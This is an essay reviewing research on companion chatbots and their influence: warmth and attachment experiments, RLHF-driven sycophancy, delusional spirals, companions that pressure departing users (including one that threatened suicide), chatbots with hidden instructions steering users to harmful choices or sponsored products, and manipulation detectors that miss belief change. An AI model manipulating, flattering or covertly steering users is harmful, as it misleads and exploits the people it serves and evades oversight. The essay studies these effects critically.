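Most people listen more to an old friend than to a stranger who gives the same advice. Some argue that companion chatbots are especially influential for the same reason. A user who becomes attached to a friendly companion comes back more often, confides in it and trusts it, so its suggestions count for more than a stranger's would. Knox and colleagues expect companions to be more persuasive than ordinary language models because users are attached to them and because they may know intimate things about their users. Gausen likewise suggests that a system could use rapport, or what it has learned through a relationship, to persuade more effectively.

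Some of these steps may reinforce each other. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a loop in which people disclose more to a companion because it responds with approval and doesn't seem to judge them, and the disclosure deepens the relationship and their reliance on the companion. All of this is plausible. Researchers have shown fairly well that a warm manner produces attachment, but they have much less evidence that attachment makes a chatbot more convincing.

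### Setting warmth by degrees

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots with different degrees of relationship-seeking. Simply comparing people who use companions with people who don't would reveal little about attachment, since lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion. At the high end, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and gradually confided in the user. At the low end, it was formal and distant.

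They set the degree with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works from. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model towards some trait. If *a* stands for the original activations and *v* for the vector, the next layer receives

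*a* + λ*v*

where λ sets the strength. To find *v*, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a friendly reply with a reserved one. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the friendly replies more probable and subtracting it made the reserved ones more probable. The trials used five settings of λ, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving Llama-3.1-70B as it was. A typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a setting of 0.28.

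A separate test confirmed that 297 people perceived steadily more warmth as λ rose, while the replies remained coherent. The setting was also hard to undo. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, its score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that relied on written instructions. But models steered towards relationship-seeking were also much more sycophantic, so flattery may explain some of the effects.

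The two trials included 3,534 British adults. In the longer one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had one conversation and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and gave half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

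### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a gambler may crave the next bet long after betting stops being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was how strongly people agreed, at the end of each week, that they felt sad their conversations were over.

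People found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation for the warm chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. But sadness at parting averaged 6 points higher with the warm chatbots and rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, somewhat faster where the chatbot was warmer.

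Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot, so the rise may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a craving that built up day by day. But other measures suggest that the attachment was real. People who had used the warm chatbots for a month were 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, while a single conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later.

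The researchers also offered participants the chance to say goodbye before the chatbot's servers shut down. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing for the extra time this took. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people in the trial with only one conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. The share of people who said goodbye did not differ significantly between warm and cold chatbots, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version too.

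The table shows the effect of each of two changes over the four weeks. "Warm" combines the two settings above zero, and "cold" combines the two below zero.

| Outcome (points out of 100) | Warm chatbot instead of cold | Personal topics instead of politics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6, could be chance |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2, could be chance | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
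| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of about 0.5, and people were less attached to the warmest version. The researchers compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human. The typical model of 2025, at 0.28, was close to the peak, so a developer could get the strongest attachment without building an unusually affectionate model.

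Warm chatbots did not improve people's wellbeing. They lifted mood by about 2.5 points immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact into scores for emotional and social health. Users of warm and cold chatbots differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health, with plausible values from −0.05 to 0.05, so any real difference must be very small. They did not differ detectably in social health either.

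After a month, people who discussed personal matters with a chatbot had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. This may be because the policy discussions helped, since those who discussed personal matters ended up about level with people who had talked to a chatbot only once.

### One more person in 23

Averages can hide unusual reactions, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's liking and wanting changed. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more without growing sadder at parting. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency.

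This pattern was more common among people with warm chatbots. To express the difference, the researchers borrowed a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

1 ÷ (share affected among the exposed − share affected among the others) = 23

The shares therefore differ by 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points, which fits a rise from roughly 21% with a cold chatbot to 25% with a warm one. Discussing personal topics instead of policy had about the same effect. Discussing personal topics with a warm chatbot produced one more case for every 11 people than discussing policy with a cold one, a difference of about 9 points. Mara's users are in a similar position, since they go to a warm character to talk about their lives.

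The researchers classified people only by whether their ratings went up or down, so anyone whose sadness rose and enjoyment fell, even slightly, counts as a case. The figure of 23 therefore does not mean that one user in 23 becomes addicted. The comparison is with a deliberately cold chatbot, rather than an ordinary one or none. The statistical evidence is only moderately strong because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. Still, the result shows that a chatbot's manner can make this pattern more common in a fairly ordinary sample of adults.

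### A belief nobody argued for

Repeated contact with a warm chatbot also changed what people believed about AI in general. After four weeks, people who had used one rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem. They also scored 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious, has emotions or feels pain when insulted. A single conversation made no detectable difference to that score a month later. Most people still thought that AI was not conscious.

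Nobody had told the chatbot to argue that AI is conscious, and the positions it argued for in the policy discussions were on unrelated subjects, such as those in opinion polls. The change in belief must have come from how the chatbot behaved, perhaps because people believed its expressions of feeling and stories of lived experience. For comparison, the chatbots that openly argued for a presidential candidate in Lin and colleagues' American experiment moved support by 2 to 3 points on a similar scale. The comparison is loose, because few people hold views about machine consciousness as firmly as their views about Donald Trump.

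This is influence without persuasion, since the chatbot changed a belief without anyone intending it to and without giving reasons. The changed belief could also make other kinds of influence easier. If Mara says she will be lonely without her user, the plea should work better on someone who half believes that Mara can be lonely. Nobody seems to have tested this, but attachment might give a companion power that a stranger lacks partly in this way.

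### Time, disclosure and advice

The trials provide little evidence about whether attachment makes people spend more time with a chatbot, because the researchers fixed the schedule and paid people to keep to it. When people say they will seek AI companionship in future, that shows only what they intend to do.

People's comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the chatbot, far higher than any other measure of attachment. Warmth added only 2.5 points, so people will evidently confide in a fairly cold chatbot. The subject of conversation mattered more, and the gap in disclosure between personal and policy conversations grew from about 4 points to 9 over the month. An operator that wants to learn about its users may do better by asking about their lives than by making the chatbot affectionate.

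People also readily follow a chatbot's advice after a single conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. More than 60% of those given high-stakes advice also said they had followed it. The researchers judged the stakes by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was.

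These figures probably overstate chatbots' influence. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although they had only chatted about hobbies. People may also report following advice to do something they had already planned. The difference between the groups, about 16 percentage points, is therefore a better measure of what the advice conversations added. Still, if people follow an unfamiliar chatbot's advice this often after 20 minutes, there may be limited room for attachment to increase the rate.

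When Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o people's demographic details and questionnaire answers, the share who followed its advice rose slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase might have little to do with rapport, because advice that takes account of a person's job and health is likely to be more useful.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personalisation matters more as people get to know a chatbot. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships with other people. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another group's had a profile of the user drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third group's had only the current conversation.

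Personalisation had few of the effects that people worry about. It did not make users feel closer to the chatbot, report disclosing more, or regret what they had shared. In a task where the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, people with a personalised chatbot accepted no more impossible suggestions than people without one. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of tests.

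On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know you too soon. But the chatbots with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so their instructions to personalise must have put people off in some other way.

Familiarity seemed to matter more than personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, disclosed more and became more willing to take its advice. The argument about attachment predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not establish that closeness made people more receptive. Everyone used a chatbot every day, so there was no comparison group to show how answers would have changed without one. Closeness and receptiveness could also both have grown because people found the advice useful, as their rising ratings of the chatbot's competence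 suggest.

By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. The researchers also report that participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. The study followed them for only five days, but if the change lasted, it would matter for influence, because someone who stops asking friends has fewer chances to hear that the chatbot is wrong.

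### Warmth can make an argument weaker

In the most direct test of warmth and persuasion, a friendly manner did not make the assistant more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade*, from May 2026, describes the experiment, in which 407 British adults read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered again.

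All participants heard the same counterarguments, but presented in different ways. The warm versions opened with a greeting and praise such as "Great question", and added emojis. The versions with personal context mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. Some participants got both warmth and personal context, and others got neither.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding either warmth or personal context alone made the reduction about 7 points smaller, while an assistant with both reduced confidence about as much as the plain version. The two 7-point differences are tentative, since they were no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the length and readability of the replies. But nothing in the results suggests that either feature made the assistant more persuasive.

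Neither feature detectably changed people's decisions. Of the participants who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. A plain, unfamiliar chatbot was thus enough to make most of the participants who had first approved the budget abandon the experts' recommendation, though the city was fictional and they had nothing to lose.

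The results on trust also conflict with what the argument about attachment assumes. Neither warmth nor personal context significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant. People who trusted its competence more moved further from the experts, but among people with the same level of that trust, those with more emotional trust moved less. The researchers measured trust after the decision, so trust may have resulted from persuasion rather than caused it.

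A few other studies give trust or rapport a larger role. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, followed 770 people who talked to one of four models about polarising topics such as climate change. They conclude that the models persuaded only susceptible people, through trust in AI and emotional appeals. But trust in AI in general is different from attachment to one chatbot. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had people discuss a topic with two AI agents, one of which tried to persuade both the person and the other agent. People changed their attitudes most when the discussion followed an icebreaker and the other agent gave in. This suggests that a little rapport can help persuasion, but the effect may depend on the social pressure of seeing the other agent agree.

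The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a friendly tone makes any argument more convincing. It doesn't rule out an effect of real attachment, because a compliment and an emoji from a chatbot someone has just met are a poor substitute for a year of conversations with Mara.

### Inside real companion chats

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, excluding those that were only fictional role play. They looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. They found at least one in 63.2% of the 114 conversation histories.

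That percentage should be read with care because the list includes sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. Asking a character about its "life as a spy" counted. Behaviours more closely tied to influence were less common. In 22 histories (about 19%), people treated the companion's personal advice or judgements as trustworthy. In 13 (11%), they let it judge emotionally important questions, such as whether they were overthinking a problem with a partner. One man asked a character called Psychologist whether he should still try to contact a woman he liked.

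These behaviours were also concentrated in a few people's chats, with five histories containing about 61% of the messages that showed any of them. If attachment does increase influence, it may therefore affect a few users a lot and the rest little, and an average over thousands of people would tend to hide this.

The researchers found evidence of relational harm, such as distress or dependency connected with the companion, in 12 histories (10.5%). Harm often appeared alongside overreliance, but the researchers could not determine whether overreliance caused it. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, half had histories covering a few hours or less. People who agree to donate their private chats may also differ from those who refuse.

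The same chats contain examples of good influence. One user took a companion's advice to talk to other people about her problems and said that doing so helped her. *AI Companions*, the report from the Stanford workshop, describes possible benefits, drawing partly on a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users. These benefits include less loneliness, a safe place to explore one's identity, practice at social skills and support for people who have none elsewhere. The report adds that the features behind them can also produce dependency, isolation and manipulation, and it treats the net effect as an open question.

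These benefits do not necessarily conflict with the lack of improvement in the trials. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones in a sample of the general population. Luettgau and colleagues, who also found no lasting gain in wellbeing, compared advice with a chat about hobbies. Neither comparison shows how a companion affects an isolated person who would otherwise talk to no one. Such a person may benefit most from a companion, but may also have few friends to question its advice.

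### The link without a direct test

No published experiment has made some people more attached to a chatbot than others and then measured whether the chatbot could persuade them more easily. *Personalized to Persuade* varied warmth but allowed no time for attachment to form. Akbulut and colleagues allowed a few days, but did not vary closeness or have the chatbot argue for anything. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert political argument had little effect. People who already trusted the assistant shifted their views slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

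Kirk and colleagues have collected much of the missing evidence. Every week, their participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the chatbot and talked to it about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers have held those results for a separate paper. If the warm chatbots changed more minds or raised more money, particularly in the later weeks, that would be the first good evidence that attachment makes a chatbot more persuasive. A null result would be less decisive, because 20 conversations of five to ten minutes total only about two and a half hours.

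Attachment could increase a companion's influence by keeping the user coming back, even if it doesn't make the companion's arguments more convincing. A user who opens the app every evening gives the operator hundreds of chances a year to raise a subject, and she supplies the personal details that make advice fit her life.

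## Influence that follows the operator's income

How an operator uses its chances to influence users depends partly on how it makes money. An operator that depends on good ratings gains from a chatbot that flatters, though the flattery can arise without anyone planning it. One that sells subscriptions or advertising gains from longer conversations, and one that takes commissions gains from slanted advice.

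### How ratings reward flattery

In post-training, raters usually pick the better of two replies to the same message. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot until its replies score highly.

The problem starts with which replies people choose. Someone who writes that her boss is a bully may prefer a reply that agrees to one that asks what happened. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that five leading assistants were consistently sycophantic and that people's ratings tended to favour replies matching the user's views over accurate ones. The reward model receives only people's choices, not their reasons, so it learns to treat agreement as a mark of quality in itself, as *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains.

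Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, and the model starts out agreeing in half of its replies. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the odds of agreement change like this:

new odds = old odds × (55 ÷ 45)^(1/β)

The setting β limits how far training can move the model from its starting point, with smaller values allowing more movement. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the model agrees in about 88% of its replies. Real training is more complicated, but raters with a slight preference for agreement can still produce a chatbot that agrees most of the time.

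*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the same account of how the problem arises and proposes a change to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that would stop agreement from increasing. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no number of ratings can remove the problem. Both could be right, because the proposed correction changes the training instead of adding more ratings.

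Time spent can have the same effect as ratings. Suppose Mara's operator tries two system prompts on different users each week and keeps whichever produces longer sessions. If people talk a little longer when Mara takes their side in a quarrel, the prompts the operator keeps will tend to make her more agreeable, even if the operator never reads a conversation. Whether this unplanned influence counts as manipulation depends on the definition, but it affects the user either way.

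### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeated agreement from a chatbot affects people. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They had to remove approving language from the neutral version's replies because the model tended to agree even without being told to.

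Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. They still favored friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with others.

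Both differences are small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. One possible explanation is that the sycophantic chatbot made other people seem less understanding by comparison. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, while the gap was 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic one.

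The flattery did not make people detectably more certain of their views or less humble about them. But they were more inclined to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice than on the other versions' advice, and its advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. The main effects were not detectably stronger in people with weak social ties, so the results don't suggest that only isolated people are affected.

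In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so a developer that looked only at user preference would have picked that version. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Delusions

A chatbot's agreement can also strengthen delusional beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left someone highly confident of outlandish ideas. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations from people who said chatbots had harmed them. In every case, the chatbot had professed romantic love or close friendship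 and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Some users believed they and the chatbot had discovered fantastical technologies.

These logs show that chatbots have encouraged delusions in real conversations. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers studied only people who reported harm. They also don't show whether the same people would have developed delusions anyway, which matters in lawsuits over harm to users as well. It is plausible that chatbots contribute, because in psychological models of psychosis, an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people endorse it without question than if they test it against reality.

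The paper on ideal Bayesians presents a mathematical model in which a sycophantic chatbot can draw a user into a spiral even if the user updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. In the model, restricting the chatbot to true statements makes spirals less common but does not eliminate them.

Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are watching him, and the chatbot mentions only true facts that fit his suspicion, such as how common doorbell cameras have become. If he takes these facts for a fair sample, his suspicion grows, and the next reply supports the stronger suspicion. The model shows that such a spiral can happen without a lie or a clinical disorder, but it can't be used to estimate how many people experience one.

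### When a user says goodbye

Most companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their operators have reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app.

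On five of the six apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure or a similar tactic to delay the user's departure. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and the only one of the six that sold no premium extras.

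The contrast with Flourish suggests that income matters, but six apps are too few to show that it does. Chai carried advertisements and sold extras, yet its rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. Users write the characters on Character.ai, so some of the clingy behavior may come from people who enjoy writing possessive boyfriends, though the operator can still decide whether to allow it.

De Freitas and his co-authors then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and said goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five lines taken from real apps, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

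| Companion's reply to "goodbye" | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say before the user goes | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43, no clear difference |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
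| Says that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48, no clear difference |
| Says that it exists only for the user and begs | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the chat longer. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times, but the absolute change was small, from about a quarter of a message to between three and four messages. Even the most effective line added less than a minute and a half on average.

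People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The teasing line made them curious, while several of the others made them angry enough to answer back. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the tactics. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Some still offered to come back later after Jessie had "grabbed" them by the arm.

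Guilt did not explain the effect, which is unsurprising after 15 minutes with a stranger. Guilt might work better on someone who has known Mara for a year. The teasing line did not need a bond to work. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

The last column of the table gives an operator a reason to prefer some tactics to others. Begging and physical restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. The teasing line kept people longest and produced no detectable backlash, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. According to a later summary by De Freitas (2026) in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, people have some natural protection, because curiosity is less likely to keep them talking when they perceive manipulative intent.

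These experiments measured how many extra minutes people stayed, not whether they came back the next day, so they don't show that the apps created a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a four-week follow-up in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. This is evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive.

Longer relationships can involve more extreme pressure. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes pressed unwanted sexual advances. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited people largely through online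 communities and public posts, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that some users encounter worse than the pleas in the audit.

### Advice with a hidden purpose

An operator that earns a commission needs the user to make a particular choice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people ask GPT-4o about buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or about an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that did not exist and one with hidden subscription costs.

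One version of the chatbot tried to help. Another had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third had the same instructions and a list of established manipulation tactics.

In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative version. With the helpful version, the rate was 28% according to the paper's results section, or 36% according to its abstract. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative versions and 13% with the helpful one. The list of tactics did not increase switching, so someone who wants a model to give slanted advice may only need to give it a goal.

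The products were imaginary, and participants worked from a ready-made question about someone else's needs. They would probably have taken more care with their own money. The gap in the emotional scenarios is still large enough to be concerning, because many people now take emotional problems to chatbots.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) used questions closer to everyday life. Each of its 1,035 participants picked one, such as whether to start investing or how to cope with loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o. The researchers gave some chatbots a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent or promoting risky investments, and gave others a benevolent hidden aim or none. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief that served it. The researchers checked beliefs only right after the conversation, so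 the change may not have lasted.

### What detectors miss

Software that scans for manipulation could be used to check millions of private chats, and Shen and colleagues found that scores from existing methods had little or no correlation with belief change. They applied four methods to their conversations and compared the nine resulting scores with how far each person's belief had moved. Eight scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

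An investigator who used the detectors' scores to find the most influential conversations would do little better than by picking at random. The detectors may still have done their original job of finding manipulative language, since a mild suggestion can change someone's belief when a guilt trip doesn't. The comparison was also a hard test, because it counted belief changes in either direction and included chatbots with no hidden aim.

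Asking a language model to predict the change directly worked somewhat better. Given a transcript and a person's first rating, four models made predictions that correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. But their average errors were between 14 and 17 points on a 100-point scale. People's ratings moved by almost 16 points on average, so guessing that nobody would change would have produced errors of about the same size.

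### Sponsored recommendations

Advertising gives large operators an interest in what users buy. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop in May 2025. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and these reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. Showing advertisements with answers is not evidence that either company slants the answers themselves to sell something.

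In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the effects of slanted replies. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
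| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. A chat window alone therefore made little difference, but a model instructed to sell made a large one. The warning and labels may have helped slightly, though the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Results were similar across five models, including the open-weight models DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.

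The chatbots sold sponsored books partly by making the other books less appealing. Sponsored books were most successful in conversations where the chatbot added warnings about the others or described them flatly. The chatbots almost always praised the sponsored books, so the effect of that praise is harder to isolate. A shopper might get bad advice even after checking every statement about the sponsored book and finding nothing false.

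These effects are far larger than the effect of covert political argument in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues. The shoppers had asked for a recommendation, so the operator's aim fitted the conversation from the start. They also had little at stake. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the others on average, and people may care little which of several decent novels they get. The study doesn't show how many people would accept a bad pension on similar advice.

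Users have one simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This makes sense if the steering depends on describing some options warmly and others barely at all. But people have to think of asking, and most shoppers in the book experiment had no idea anything was wrong.

### Romance scams

Some operators want the user's savings. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds an intimate friendship by text over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) report in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* that all 34 insiders interviewed about scam operations since mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT daily. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the victim's chat history.

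No source reported a scam in which AI handled the whole friendship. Insiders said that using trafficked workers still cost less than paying for the models, and senior staff took over to extract the money. The scams are therefore good evidence that language models assist serious harm, but not that a chatbot can carry out such a fraud alone.

A small trial suggests that a chatbot could handle much of the friendship stage. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with a person and a chatbot, believing both were human. They trusted the chatbot more, and ten of them (46%) installed an app it recommended, compared with four (18%) for the human. These numbers are small, and the two recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, so some of the difference may have come from the apps. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters.

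Three widely used safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. Most messages in such a scam are friendly and harmless on their own, so filters have little to flag.

Surprisingly, the scammers relied on ChatGPT, a closed model from one of the best-known companies in the industry, even though they had good reason to avoid scrutiny. Because managers feared government surveillance, they told workers to avoid Chinese models. Workers reached ChatGPT through software that hid their location.

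### Do users leave?

An economist might expect much of this to correct itself. A company that depends on repeat customers has reason not to annoy or cheat them, since they can cancel, complain or move to a competitor. Switching chatbots is often easy, and De Freitas and colleagues say that companion apps eventually lose many of their users.

Some of the evidence supports this. After the experiment with Jessie, participants complained on Reddit that she was "clingy" and "possessive", and compared her to former partners. People also reacted against hidden selling once they learned about it. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1, then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the versions with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, from about 35%. The researchers call this drop modest, but it means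 that about one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds.

Ordinary users are not told this. Only 22% of shoppers who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 15% did when it was instructed to hide its purpose. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, at least three-quarters of people rated the manipulative chatbots helpful. Between 13% and 29% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the financial scenarios, but fewer than 10% did in the emotional ones. People who think a product has helped them won't leave it for misleading them.

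Flattery is even harder for the market to correct, because people like it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, more than half of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives, so a developer that made its model more candid might lose customers. Losing customers hardly affects scammers, who expect to abandon each victim once the money is gone.

None of these studies followed paying customers to see who cancelled, so the evidence on leaving is mostly what users said they intended to do. It suggests that competition discourages behaviour that users both notice and dislike. Mara's operator could lose subscribers by having her beg them to stay, but would probably lose far fewer by having her take their side in every quarrel or mention as they leave that she has something to tell them.

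## Open weights and very small operators

Mara's operator can pay a developer for access to a closed language model, pay a hosting service to run an open-weight one, or download the weights and run them on its own computer. The app looks the same to the user in each case, but the choice affects who else could notice that Mara pleads with people who try to leave, and who could do anything about it.

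### What changes with a download

The developer of a closed model can check messages for abuse and close the account of an operator that breaks its terms of use. If the developer closed the account of Mara's operator, Mara would stop replying until the operator found another model, which might give her a noticeably different personality.

A hosting service has similar powers, but they matter less because the operator can take the same weights to a competitor and run the same Mara there. If the operator runs the model itself, no AI company handles the conversations or can withdraw the model. The developer may have attached conditions to the download, but it has no routine way to find out whether someone is breaking them.

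The developer also can't correct a downloaded model that turns out to encourage delusions. It can only publish a better version and hope people switch. Some users would count this as an advantage, since a companion can keep its character for as long as someone runs the model. OpenCharacter (2024), a companion site built by one developer, began as an attempt to recreate an older version of Character.AI's website after users complained about the new design and stricter filters.

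A developer's oversight often fails even with closed models, as it did with the romance scammers who used ChatGPT every day. But OpenAI could at least have found and banned them, which no developer can do to someone running downloaded weights.

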